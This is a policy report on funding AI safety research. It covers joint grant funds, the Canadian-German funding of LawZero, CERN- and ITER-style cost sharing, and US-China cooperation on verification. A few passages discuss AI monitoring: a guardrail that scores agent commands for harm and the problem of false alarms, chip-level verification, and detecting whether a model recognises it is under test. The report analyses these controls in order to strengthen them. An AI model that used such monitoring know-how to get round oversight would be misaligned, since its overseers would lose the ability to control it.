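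A more serious risk is that a joint fund will support only the work that every funder likes. The size of this risk depends on the voting rule. Suppose three funders each dislike 30% of good proposals, for unrelated reasons. If every funder has a veto, only 34% of good proposals pass (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If a proposal needs just one willing funder, 97% pass, because all three funders reject only 2.7%. The Alignment Project's separate agreements seem closer to the second rule. They complicate the fund, but they also prevent the most cautious backer from blocking unusual work.

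A restriction on what a shared fund supports can have the same effect as a veto. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the AI Safety Fund pays only for research on deployed versions of leading models. A practical reason for this is that outsiders seldom get access to unreleased models. But a developer would first encounter a new danger in an unreleased model, and the companies that could grant access are the ones paying for the fund.

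A strong lead organisation helps a fund move quickly, but leaves it vulnerable if that organisation withdraws or closes. If the British institute runs no similar programme in 2026, the fifteen other backers will lose their shared route to researchers. The AI Safety Fund lost its independent manager when Meridian closed. An agreement that named a successor and set aside enough money for one more round would reduce this risk. The risk matters to researchers because a laboratory that hires someone on an 18-month grant needs to know well before the grant ends whether it can apply for another.

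Pooling funds does little to prevent free riding. Google and Meta are not among the Alignment Project's named backers, but they can read any paper that comes out of it. The companies that do pay may want goodwill as well as research. A company of OpenAI's size can easily justify contributing £5.6 million as good publicity, but it could not easily justify £500 million that way.

### When a matched pound adds nothing

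How much private money a matching scheme adds to safety research depends on what companies would have given without it. Suppose a government puts £10 million into a safety fund on condition that a company matches it. Governments often announce that public money has drawn in private money, and here the minister might say that every public pound produced two pounds of research. That is true only if the company would otherwise have given nothing to safety research.

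| Company's gift without the scheme | Total research without the scheme | Total research with the scheme | Research added per public pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 million | £10 million | £20 million | £1.00 |
| £6 million | £6 million | £20 million | £1.40 |
| Nothing | Nothing | £20 million | £2.00 |

In the first row, the company's match adds nothing because the company has moved money it would have given anyway into the joint fund. Each public pound still pays for a pound of research. The match also adds nothing if the company would have given nothing to outsiders but finds its £10 million by cutting its own safety team. The fund can add no research at all if a foundation would also have paid the same researchers and now spends its money on something unrelated.

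OpenAI's contribution is harder to classify, because neither the company nor the government described it as a match. OpenAI claims that its money let the fund support more vetted projects. Its £5.6 million ($7.5 million) would cover about twelve projects at the average of £450,000 each. The claim is plausible, since the institute had already shortlisted more projects than it eventually funded. But it would be wrong if the British government would otherwise have paid for those projects, or if OpenAI would otherwise have given the same money to other independent researchers. Only people inside the two organisations could know what would have happened, and even they may not be sure.

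Funders can at least ask applicants whether their research would happen without a grant. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*, the institute's smaller Challenge Fund was meant for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". The Alignment Project's five criteria (relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver) include no such test. Under "philanthropic fit", reviewers for the multi-agent call ask whether there is a clear reason why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem. This is a better test, because reviewers can judge for themselves whether a company could sell the result, whereas any applicant can claim that a project would not happen without a grant.

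A government could also match only the part of a gift that exceeds the company's past giving. If a company has averaged £4 million a year and now offers £10 million, the government would add £6 million. But a company that has never given anything would get a full match for money it may have planned to give anyway, and a regular donor could give less for a year to lower its average. The government could avoid both problems by letting private funders choose first and then funding good projects they pass over, but a company that expects this has less reason to give.

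An inexpensive survey could help show how much research the Alignment Project made possible. Forty-one shortlisted proposals did not get a grant, and funding them all at the average grant size would have cost about £18 million. A year or two later, the institute could ask those applicants whether they did the work anyway and who paid for it. If most found other money, the sixty winners might have found it too, in which case the fund added less than its size suggests. If most of the projects never started, the next backer would have a much stronger reason to contribute.

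## Laboratories and programmes paid for by several governments

Governments that want one team to work on a problem for years can pay for a laboratory together. A grant fund leaves researchers at their own universities and may stop after one round. On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for LawZero, the Montréal non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025. That is about US$214 million at C$1.40 to the US dollar, roughly six times the Alignment Project's £27 million.

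### What Canada and Germany are buying

Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million (more than C$160 million), according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. Thomas Jarzombek, a state secretary in Germany's digital ministry, put each country's share at €100 million, according to rbb's *Bundesdigitalministerium* (2026). The total is C$300 million, C$310 million or C$320 million, depending on the source. The differences, of up to C$20 million, are probably due to rounding.

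The announcement was for "up to" C$300 million, so the figure is a ceiling, although BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, wrote that LawZero had "secured" that amount. LawZero (2026) did not disclose the period, the payment schedule or any conditions. LawZero can spend up to C$100 million a year if the money covers three years, or C$50 million a year if it covers six.

The legal form of the funding is also unclear. LawZero calls the money a "joint investment", and Jarzombek spoke of investing. A non-profit has no shares to sell, so a grant seems most likely, but a loan or a research contract is possible. A government that gives a grant usually accepts that the work may fail, while one that signs a contract could demand particular results and might own them.

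LawZero chose to be a non-profit to protect itself from market and government pressure, BetaKit reported. Two governments will now be by far its largest funders. It raised an initial $30 million from donors, according to The Logic, so government money could make up nearly 90% of the combined total, though later grants, including one from the Gates Foundation, would lower that share a little. LawZero has an independent board, whose members and advisers include former prime ministers of New Zealand and Sweden. The board offers some protection, but it can't do much if one government threatens to withhold half the budget.

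LawZero plans to spend the money on more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, which it will set up with the companies Hypertec and 5C. It hasn't published a breakdown, but if half the money went to compute at $2.50 per chip-hour, it would buy about 43 million hours, enough to run about 1,600 chips continuously for three years. That is a lot of compute for a safety group, but even the full C$300 million would not cover the $360 million training run estimated at the start of this report. LawZero will therefore probably have to work on a smaller scale or build on models that others have trained.

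The money is for a system called Scientist AI. LawZero wants it to explain evidence and answer questions without having goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes a design with two main parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. LawZero (2025) hopes such a system could also help with drug discovery.

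Scientist AI's main safety use would be as a guardrail for AI agents. If an agent tried to run a command that deletes a company's database, for example, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the command causes harm, and ordinary software would block the command if the estimate exceeded a limit that people had set. Scientist AI would need to make accurate estimates to do this, but it would not need goals of its own.

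However, rare harms are hard to estimate well. Suppose agents issue a million commands a day, of which ten are harmful. A guardrail that catches nine of the ten, and wrongly stops one harmless command in a thousand, raises about 1,009 alarms a day, over 99% of them false. The company may then switch it off. A useful guardrail would therefore have to be far more accurate, including on kinds of harm absent from its training data.

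The two governments want more than safety from the project. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, described it as strengthening "sovereign AI capacity", and the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, mentioned jobs. Their German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, mentioned technological sovereignty. These aims probably made the money easier to get. They also make it harder to say how much of the C$300 million pays for AI safety research, since a data centre in Canada would serve industrial policy even if Scientist AI failed.

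Germany is paying for AI capability separately. Its innovation agency, SPRIND, is running a €125 million competition to build laboratories that can compete with the United States and China. The ten finalists come from Germany, Britain, France, Switzerland and Italy (SPRIND, 2026). Because Germany is the only government funding the competition, it avoids most of the bargaining over shares that a joint laboratory involves.

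### Programmes with more members and less money

Ten governments and bodies launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) covers four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of more countries. The members promised no money in the statement and qualified several of their plans with "as appropriate".

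The American government separately announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as fake images and voices. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) set aside $3.8 million, partly for building skills in poorer countries. Australia promised A$2.2 million a year (about $1.4 million), South Korea $7.2 million over four years, and the Knight Foundation, an American charity, $3 million. These pledges add up to about $10 million with one year of the Korean money, or $15 million with all four years, so the $11 million figure seems to include little more than the first year.

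Each government controlled its own contribution, so the funding was a set of national programmes on one theme. It was also fragile, since the Trump administration closed USAID in 2025 and it is unclear how much of the $3.8 million had reached researchers by then. The network survived under a new name without the word "safety", and its members have jointly tested models, including AI agents.

Joint tests are cheap and can save money. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) argues that institutes can gain economies of scale by dividing up research instead of duplicating it. If ten institutes each spent $2 million on the same test, the total would be $20 million. If one built it and the other nine spent $200,000 each to adapt it, the total would be $3.8 million. The saving is smaller if the institutes distrust each other's work and repeat it, and CSIS cautions that cooperation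 takes staff time and possibly money. It is also unclear whether membership leads to spending. Germany signed the network's founding statement but did not become a member in its own right, and it has now promised one non-profit about ten times the network's opening pledges.

The Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) also has a joint programme, the Trusted AI initiative, worth $85 million according to press reports of 1 November 2026. It is unclear from the name how much of this is for safety research. Governments use "trusted" for chips, networks and data centres from friendly suppliers as well as for models that someone has tested, and an earlier Quad technology project helped to build a mobile network in Palau. Without a breakdown by project, it would be wrong to add the $85 million to a total for safety research. Even if all of it qualified, the average would be about $21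 million per member, much less than either government's share of the LawZero money.

### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

Many researchers and politicians want something much larger, which they often call a "CERN for AI" after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The name covers very different plans. In February 2025 the European Commission compared a €20 billion fund for large computing centres to CERN. The centres would mostly help European companies and scientists train models.

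*Building CERN for AI* (2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, sets out one of the most detailed plans for a laboratory. European countries and close partners such as Britain and Canada would develop trustworthy general-purpose models themselves, so that researchers could make safety part of the design and study the models without needing a company's permission. The group has put the cost at roughly €30–35 billion over the first three years, mostly for compute, with money from public budgets and private partners. That is several times what CERN spends in a year.

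Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis go further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), proposing a consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else. Persuading or forcing every frontier developer to stop would be harder than funding the consortium, and anyone who wanted to join would have to trust it with a monopoly.

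A third proposed project would study only safety. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart, Trager, Bengio and colleagues suggest an "AI Safety Project" with skilled engineers, a large supply of compute and access to companies' models. They model it on CERN and on ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, but they don't think governments have to run it alone. They give no budget, but at $1 billion a year, such a project could employ 300 researchers at $500,000 each and rent nearly 39,000 chips around the clock.

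The safety-only version costs perhaps a tenth as much as the European one and adds no new competitor in developing AI. Its weakness is that companies may refuse to give it access to their best models, because of trade secrets or because a laboratory with staff from many countries is a tempting target for spies. It could study models that anyone can download, but these are usually less capable than the strongest ones.

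Two days before the LawZero announcement, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, asked for a global institution to supervise the AI industry, TVN24 reported. Unlike a laboratory, such a body would spend most of its budget on inspecting companies, though it would need some research staff.

### Dividing a billion dollars

Members of a joint laboratory need a cost-sharing formula, which sets how much each of them pays. One example is a safety laboratory with five members and an annual budget of $1 billion. The table uses rounded national incomes of $30 trillion for the United States, $5 trillion for Germany, $4 trillion each for Japan and Britain, and $2 trillion for Canada. The shares of AI compute are assumptions, because governments have no agreed way to measure compute.

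| Member | Equal shares | By national income | By AI compute (assumed share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $200 million | $667 million | $900 million (90%) |
| Germany | $200 million | $111 million | $25 million (2.5%) |
| Japan | $200 million | $89 million | $30 million (3%) |
| Britain | $200 million | $89 million | $30 million (3%) |
| Canada | $200 million | $44 million | $15 million (1.5%) |
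| Budget left if the United States withdraws | $800 million | $333 million | $100 million |

The United States does best with equal shares, while the other four countries prefer shares based on national income and would prefer shares based on compute even more. Under equal shares, Canada pays 0.01% of its national income, fifteen times the American rate. Equal shares do have one political advantage, since they leave no country with a strong claim to more votes than the others.

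A compute rule charges the countries whose industries create most of the danger and earn most of the profits. But it is hard to apply across borders. If an American company trains its models in a Canadian data centre, it is unclear whether Canada should pay. Counting compute by the owner's home country would avoid that problem, but companies can move their headquarters. National income is a cruder measure of who benefits, but the statistics already exist and finance ministries are used to them.

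The last row of the table is a reason to be wary of both unequal rules. If the United States withdrew, the other members could keep the budget at $1 billion only by paying 25% more under equal shares, three times as much under the income rule, and ten times as much under the compute rule. Under the compute rule, the United States would pay 90% of the budget, so it could get most of what it wanted by threatening to leave.

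Canada and Germany have split the funding for LawZero roughly in half, although Germany's economy is more than twice as large. If the split followed national income, Germany would pay about C$214 million and Canada about C$86 million. Canada is therefore paying about C$64 million more than its income would suggest, which looks reasonable because it gets the headquarters and the computing infrastructure in return.

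### How CERN and ITER share the bill

CERN's members pay in proportion to national income, averaged over several years. Its governing council can also cap any member's share of a programme. Germany pays the most, about a fifth of the total, so no country dominates the budget. A 25% cap in the five-country example would cut the American payment to $250 million. If the others split the rest in proportion to income, Germany would also pay $250 million, Japan and Britain $200 million each, and Canada $100 million. The laboratory would lose much less money if the United States withdrew, but Canada's payment would more than double.

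Yugoslavia left CERN in 1961 and Spain left in 1969, both for financial reasons, but neither had paid enough for its departure to endanger the laboratory. Spain returned in 1983. Britain had more influence without leaving. After a national review in 1985 recommended cutting Britain's subscription by about a quarter, CERN's council commissioned an outside review of how the laboratory was run.

ITER's cost-sharing formula favours the members that don't host it. The EU, as host, pays about five elevenths of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States pay about one eleventh each. Members make most of their contributions in kind, by building components at home and shipping them to France. Each government can therefore spend its contribution on its own companies, and every member has access to the technology.

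The United States has been an unreliable member of ITER. It left in the late 1990s, while the remaining partners were planning a machine at about half the cost, and rejoined in 2003. For fiscal 2008, Congress provided about $11 million of the $160 million the administration had requested. The treaty that now governs ITER barred members other than the host from withdrawing during the first ten years, and a member that withdraws still owes its share of the construction cost.

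This rule helps with the problem in the earlier example, where each of the ten countries gained more by letting the others pay. If every country put its $100 million into a common account before the research began, none could save money by leaving later. But paying in advance would not get them to sign. The founders could announce that the project will start only if all ten join, so that a country that refuses loses its $400 million net gain. But nine countries would still gain $389 million each by going ahead, and the tenth knows it. The threat not to start is believable only if the founders set the minimum number of members close to the number the project needs.

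Late delivery has hurt ITER more visibly than departures. It originally planned to produce its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, in 2016, and later moved the date to 2025. In 2024 it announced a new plan to start research operations in 2034. Defective components and the pandemic caused much of the latest delay, so late payments explain only part of it. However, the defects result partly from the formula, because factories on different continents made large parts that have to fit together.

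A safety laboratory would be less exposed to that kind of failure, since computing time from two countries does not have to fit together to the millimetre, but it would be more exposed to delays. If a member's promised compute arrived six months late, the laboratory with 300 researchers would pay $75 million in salaries to people who could not run their largest experiments. Cash contributions are safer because the laboratory can use them to rent compute from another supplier.

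### Time, people and contracts

ITER took a long time to set up. Mikhail Gorbachev proposed the idea to Ronald Reagan in 1985, and the members signed the treaty in 2006. A safety laboratory that took 21 years to set up would come too late to be useful. CERN was much quicker. Its founders signed the convention in 1953 and had their first accelerator running in 1957, though even four years is a long time in AI.

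LawZero's funding suggests that a small group of governments can move faster. Canada and Germany signed a general declaration on AI cooperation in Munich in February 2026 (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026) and announced the LawZero money seven months later. They had only two budgets to align, and LawZero already existed, with a founder both governments trusted. Other countries could join later on published terms. But a deal between two governments is easier to cancel than a treaty, and payment may still be slow after a quick announcement.

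Staff may be the tighter limit. Ho and colleagues warn that a joint safety project could draw researchers away from frontier developers, where they can influence the systems people use. If a new laboratory hired 200 researchers at $500,000 each, and 150 of them came from safety teams that could not replace them, it would spend $100 million a year to add 50 researchers to the field, or $2 million each. An office in Berlin could lower that figure by attracting physicists and mathematicians who would never have moved to San Francisco. Many of LawZero's first researchers have ties to Mila, the Québec AI institute where it started, so it has so far drawn heavily on people already working on AI.

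Governments also want some of their money to come back as jobs, contracts or facilities. Japan gave up its bid to host ITER in 2005 in exchange for European money for research facilities in Japan and about a fifth of the staff posts, which was twice its share of the cost. CERN's purchasing rules favour bidders from members that have received few contracts. Such rules raise costs, but without them some members would leave.

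The same pressure could easily arise at LawZero. If half the C$300 million went to Canadian infrastructure and the rest to staff, with two researchers in Montréal for each one in Berlin, about C$50 million would be spent in Germany, a third of what Germany put in. A German finance minister might ask for a data centre in Germany next time. Most of the value of AI safety research, unlike that of a reactor, is in results that anyone can copy, so it would be cheaper for Germany to insist on early access to the guardrail and open publication, though voters may find a new building more impressive.

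### When the laboratory becomes a competitor

A joint laboratory may also speed up the race it was meant to make safer. The risk is clearest in the European plan, which would add a well-funded developer to the market. Its supporters can reply that a public developer has no shareholders and could release models later. But governments paying €10 billion a year would probably want visible results, and falling behind American companies would embarrass them. A rule against training anything stronger than the best existing model would reduce the risk, but the laboratory would lose the prestige that attracts many of the plan's supporters.

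Safety-only projects have a milder form of the same problem. LawZero describes its goal as "advanced, safe and capable AI" and expects Scientist AI to speed up scientific discovery. A system that is good at forming and testing hypotheses could also help design better AI systems. Bengio responds that a system without goals of its own would be safer than an autonomous agent, even if it were very capable. That may be true of the system alone, but someone could connect it to software that acts on its answers, and the combination would behave much like an agent.

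Canada and Germany could limit this risk through the terms of their funding. They could pay in instalments, releasing each one only after outside researchers had tested the guardrail on agents that LawZero did not build. They could also require LawZero to publish its safety results, while an independent committee decides whether findings that mainly improve capability should stay secret. Both conditions would cost little compared with C$300 million, and they would be easier to write into an agreement before payments begin.

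## Research money between rival states

Canada and Germany are allies, so neither has much reason to fear that the other will use LawZero's results against it. The United States and China do have that fear about each other, and most frontier developers are in one of the two countries. Any research the two countries fund together would have to make both safer without helping either overtake the other. Verification research may meet that condition, because it develops ways for one state to check another's claims about the safety of its AI systems.

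### What the Venice scientists asked for

Scientists from both countries proposed joint funding for this research at their dialogue in Venice in September 2024. According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), they met to work out how to enforce the red lines from Beijing, and former heads of state joined them later in the event. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) says the research should be "conducted globally and funded by a wide range of governments and philanthropists" to keep it independent. It also proposes "a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds", which "should scale to a significant fraction of global AI research and development expenditures".

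Only the second passage lists corporations among the funders, alongside states, philanthropists and experts. Developers that inspectors may later check would prefer tools that miss things, so if companies contribute, they should have no say in choosing projects.

The signatories don't say what the fraction would be, who would hold the money or how the funders would vote. If the world spent $200 billion a year on AI research and development (an assumed figure), 1% would be $2 billion a year. That is over nine times the maximum total funding that Canada and Germany have offered LawZero.

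Independence matters more for verification than for most safety research, because both sides have to trust the same tool. Suppose China declares that a data centre only runs finished models and trains no new ones. American inspectors want to check this, but the operator doesn't want them to see its models. The operator could keep a sealed record of every piece of work the chips do. The inspectors would then pick pieces at random and rerun them on a locked computer, which reports only whether each piece matches the record and whether it was training. If 1% of the pieces are hidden training, a sample of 500 has about a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of including at least one.

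The sampling is easier than giving each side the assurance it needs. The inspectors must know that the record covers every chip, and the operator must know that the locked computer does not secretly copy its models. China would suspect a computer built only by American engineers of spying, and the Americans would suspect one built only by Chinese engineers of approving false records. Money from many governments helps only if engineers from both sides can also take the device apart, so the signatories want international teams to develop and attack such methods together.

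There is a good precedent from the Cold War. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site, and private donors paid for the American part. Two years later the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites. In 1990 they brought into force a treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit the size of tests, partly because better measurement had removed one of the main objections to it and partly because relations had improved.

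A treaty on AI could need far more verification than that. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips. Later, the coalition would rely more on tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips, if researchers can develop them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

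These limits would also apply to safety researchers. A data-filtering experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, like the one costed earlier, takes about 2 × 10²² operations, so it would need approval. The same experiment with a hundred times as many parameters and a hundred times as much text would be illegal. Cheap, unobtrusive monitoring would therefore be valuable even to scientists who mainly study other topics.

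### Which research rivals can share

Rival states can lose by working together even on a problem they both consider important. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) examines three risks of joint work. Such work can advance dangerous capabilities, including a rival's, expose sensitive information, or give a participant an opportunity to do harm, such as planting a flaw in shared software. The paper concludes that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) cites the paper for the idea of an area of mutual interest, but makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property.

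The table applies the same three tests to typical projects. The entries are rough judgments, not scores from the paper.

| Project | Advances a rival? | Exposes secrets? | Opens a route to harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking what a data centre's chips are doing | Little | Yes, if inspectors see models or chip designs | Yes, if one side plants a flaw in the device |
| Testing models for dangerous capabilities | Somewhat, since hard tests give developers something to aim at | Yes, since results reveal strengths and weaknesses | Yes, since a good test of weapons knowledge contains some |
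| Agreeing on practices, such as how to report an incident | Little | Little | Little |

Verification looks worse in the table than its reputation suggests, but most of the danger arises when inspectors use a method, not while researchers develop it. A joint team can build its first devices around old chips and models that anyone can download, which leaves no secrets to steal. But the team's work would have to cover more than one make of chip. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says Chinese companies are placing few orders for Nvidia's H200 while they try to develop their own chips. A verification feature that worked only on Nvidia's chips could miss much of China's future compute.

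With tests of dangerous capabilities, it is safer to share the method than the contents. American and Chinese scientists could compare ways of noticing that a model has recognised a test without exchanging a single question about pathogens. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests technical exchanges on this problem, on the risk of losing control of AI systems, and on "sandboxes", closed environments that keep a model under test from reaching anything outside. He thinks such exchanges could improve safety without binding either country to restraint, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). (The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state, but Sheehan and the other experts it quotes on the talks are American.)

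Shared practices are the safest area for rival states to fund together, and also the cheapest. A few dozen officials and engineers need little more than a travel budget to write a common form for reporting incidents, so this work doesn't need a large joint fund. Verification is a much better reason to pool money because it requires laboratories, hardware and years of engineering.

Governments may need to pay for chip mechanisms before there is a treaty to verify, because the mechanisms take years to develop and a treaty signed without them may be unenforceable. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, doubts that arms control is the right framework for AI at this stage, because the United States and China see the risks differently and lack the data for negotiations. He prefers to start with standards and guidelines, and he may well be right about the next few years.

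The narrowing gap between the two countries' models also affects the risk of sharing research. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3% on benchmark scores after a September release, down from about 15% earlier in the year. China now has less to learn from American researchers, so sharing should do less harm to the United States. But American officials may guard a small lead more closely than a large one.

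### Three ways to pay

The Venice proposal is closest to a common fund. Suppose the United States and China each pay $40 million a year and ten other countries pay $20 million between them. One board chooses the best projects anywhere, and a team with members in Boston and Beijing can get a single grant. But if legislators in each rival state forbid its share from reaching the other's laboratories, only the $20 million from the other countries can fund projects anywhere. If one rival leaves, the other would pay two thirds of the remaining budget and would probably leave too. Capping the two large shares would make the smaller countries pay more for research on a problem that is mostly American and Chinese.

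With parallel funding, each government pays its own researchers to work on an agreed list of problems, and no money crosses the border. This avoids many of the legal obstacles, and legislators usually like to fund universities at home. It can fail when the countries are due to exchange results. If each country spends $50 million on half of a verification system, the first to publish gives its half away, and the other can withhold its own half and have the whole system. The countries could limit this risk by dividing the work into five stages of $10 million each and starting a new stage only after both have published their results from the previous one. The country that publishes first then risks $10 million of work at each stage instead of $50 million at once.

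Stages don't ensure that either government funds new research. A government could put the agreed label on projects it was already funding, and its rival would find this hard to detect. Parallel programmes may also produce two devices, with each side trusting only the one its own engineers built.

The third possibility is for a neutral country or a foundation to pay teams on both sides. Neither legislature has to vote for money that might help its rival, and scientists can begin before their governments agree, as the seismologists did in 1986. But this lets the two countries with the most at stake free-ride on a smaller one. Singapore has paid to host meetings of scientists, but ten years of chip engineering would cost far more. Chinese officials may also doubt that a Californian foundation is neutral, and American officials may distrust any fund with a large Chinese donor.

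A mixture of the last two looks more workable than a common fund. Each rival would pay its own researchers, and a neutral country would pay for a test site where both sides look for flaws in the results. If the national programmes cost $50 million each and the test site cost $10 million, the host would pay about 9% of the total. The rivals could leave at any time, but neither would have paid for the other's laboratories, and the test site could continue with researchers from elsewhere.

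### Laws that get in the way

Even a neutral test site needs chips, and many of the best are American. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures are meant to stop Chinese companies from using them through data centres in other countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Depending on how officials apply the measures, a laboratory in Singapore might need an American licence before a Chinese university team could log in. The laboratory could instead use older chips or have its own staff run experiments that the Chinese team designs. Either option would slow the work, but less than losing either side would.

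American export rules have long exempted fundamental research whose results the researchers intend to publish. Open publication can therefore protect a joint project legally as well as spread its benefits. The exemption doesn't cover chips, and it does little for results that are too dangerous to publish. Showing controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in Boston can also count as an export to China.

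The United States restricts some likely partners by name. In 2025 the Commerce Department added Zhipu AI and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send them American technology. Zhipu's chief executive had signed the scientists' Beijing statement the year before. The list restricts goods, software and technology, not grants as such, but a cautious university lawyer may advise against grants too.

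Research-security rules are meant to stop foreign governments from using joint projects to acquire sensitive technology. When the United States and China renewed their 1979 science agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research, and the American government said it would not support work on critical and emerging technologies. Designing a tamper-resistant chip would be unlikely to count as basic research. A 2022 American law also requires universities to tell the National Science Foundation about gifts and contracts of $50,000 or more from China. The law doesn't ban this funding, but nearly any useful research grant exceeds that sum, and a laboratory that depends on federal money may decide that a small Chinese grant isn't worth the scrutiny.

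Sending research money into China is also difficult. Under a Chinese law in force since 2017, a foreign foundation that wants an office in China must find an official sponsor and register with the police. For a temporary project, it needs a Chinese partner and must notify the authorities. An American donor could fund a professor at Tsinghua this way, but only as long as Chinese officials were content with the project.

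Both governments have good reason for such rules, since a safety project could serve as cover for theft. The Venice signatories want states to treat AI safety as a field of cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition on development of AI capabilities". To do that, the two governments could exempt only a short, public list of approved projects, with named institutions and a duty to publish. A general exemption for "safety" would be much easier to abuse.

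### What Washington and Beijing discussed in 2026

China and the United States began an official AI dialogue in September 2026, through their trade negotiators. The first session took place during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Bessent led the American side, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

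Later that month Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry calls it the China-US AI Dialogue, while the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu said the channel's value will depend on details such as what counts as an incident and who answers the call.

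An incident channel could be useful very soon. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington would need a quick way to tell Beijing that it was not an attack. The channel needs duty officers and a secure line, but not a research programme. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public. This would cost even less.

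Researchers had slightly more to gain from the next meeting of the two leaders. Earlier in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". By the three tests above, that exchange is a sensible start if the two sides share procedures and keep the most sensitive questions and results to themselves.

Trump arrived in Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit on 18 November and met Xi the next day. They talked for about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported. On 20 November Bessent said the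 two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

There is no public sign that Trump and Xi discussed money for research. Exchanging testing practices was in any case more a matter for the dialogue between officials, and the two governments scheduled its next round for 27 November. Sheehan hoped that round would make the dialogue structured and ongoing. Joint research would require such a dialogue, because somebody has to maintain the list of problems and decide when both sides have finished a stage.

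One advantage of running the dialogue through trade officials is that Bessent and He are senior enough to get decisions from their leaders. Chan also thinks official talks matter because they give people in China permission from the top to take part. But the same officials are bargaining over tariffs and critical minerals, and the current trade truce ends on 10 January 2027. A trade dispute could therefore stop technical exchanges, such as one about sandboxes. A separate agreement between research agencies would give scientists' meetings some protection from such disputes.

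American politics make a large payment unlikely soon. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Paying for research isn't regulation, though he could reasonably see verification as preparation for it. Congress would also have to approve the money, and the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections on 3 November. Some Democrats want much tougher action on AI, including Yassamin Ansari, who has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development "with urgency". The new Congress may well vote more money for safety research at home and still refuse to spend any of it in China. That refusal would rule out a common fund, though parallel funding would still be possible.

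### Money through the UN and development banks

A fund at the United Nations would not need a special agreement between the United States and China. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2025) argues for a global system centred on the UN. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Most contributors come from Chinese companies and institutes, and fewer from universities in countries such as Britain, Germany and Russia. The paper criticises export controls as part of a "zero-sum" mindset that leaves less room for cooperation, a view many American officials would read as the Chinese government's position.

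Zeng and colleagues point to a report by the UN Secretary-General on voluntary ways to finance AI "capacity-building", which mostly means giving poorer countries the skills, data and compute to use and develop AI. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI likewise recommended a global fund to narrow the gap between countries with and without these resources, though it said the fund could also support testing tools. The UN has also set up a scientific panel on AI, but the panel assesses evidence and has no laboratories to finance.

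Most of this money would therefore pay for access to AI. A data centre for start-ups in Nairobi may be an excellent investment, but it isn't AI safety research. The two aims sometimes overlap. A Kenyan institute that learned to test models in Swahili would gain skills, and it could also find safeguards that work in English but fail in Swahili. Every developer would want to know about those failures. If a $100 million fund spent 5% on such work, it would add only $5 million to safety research.

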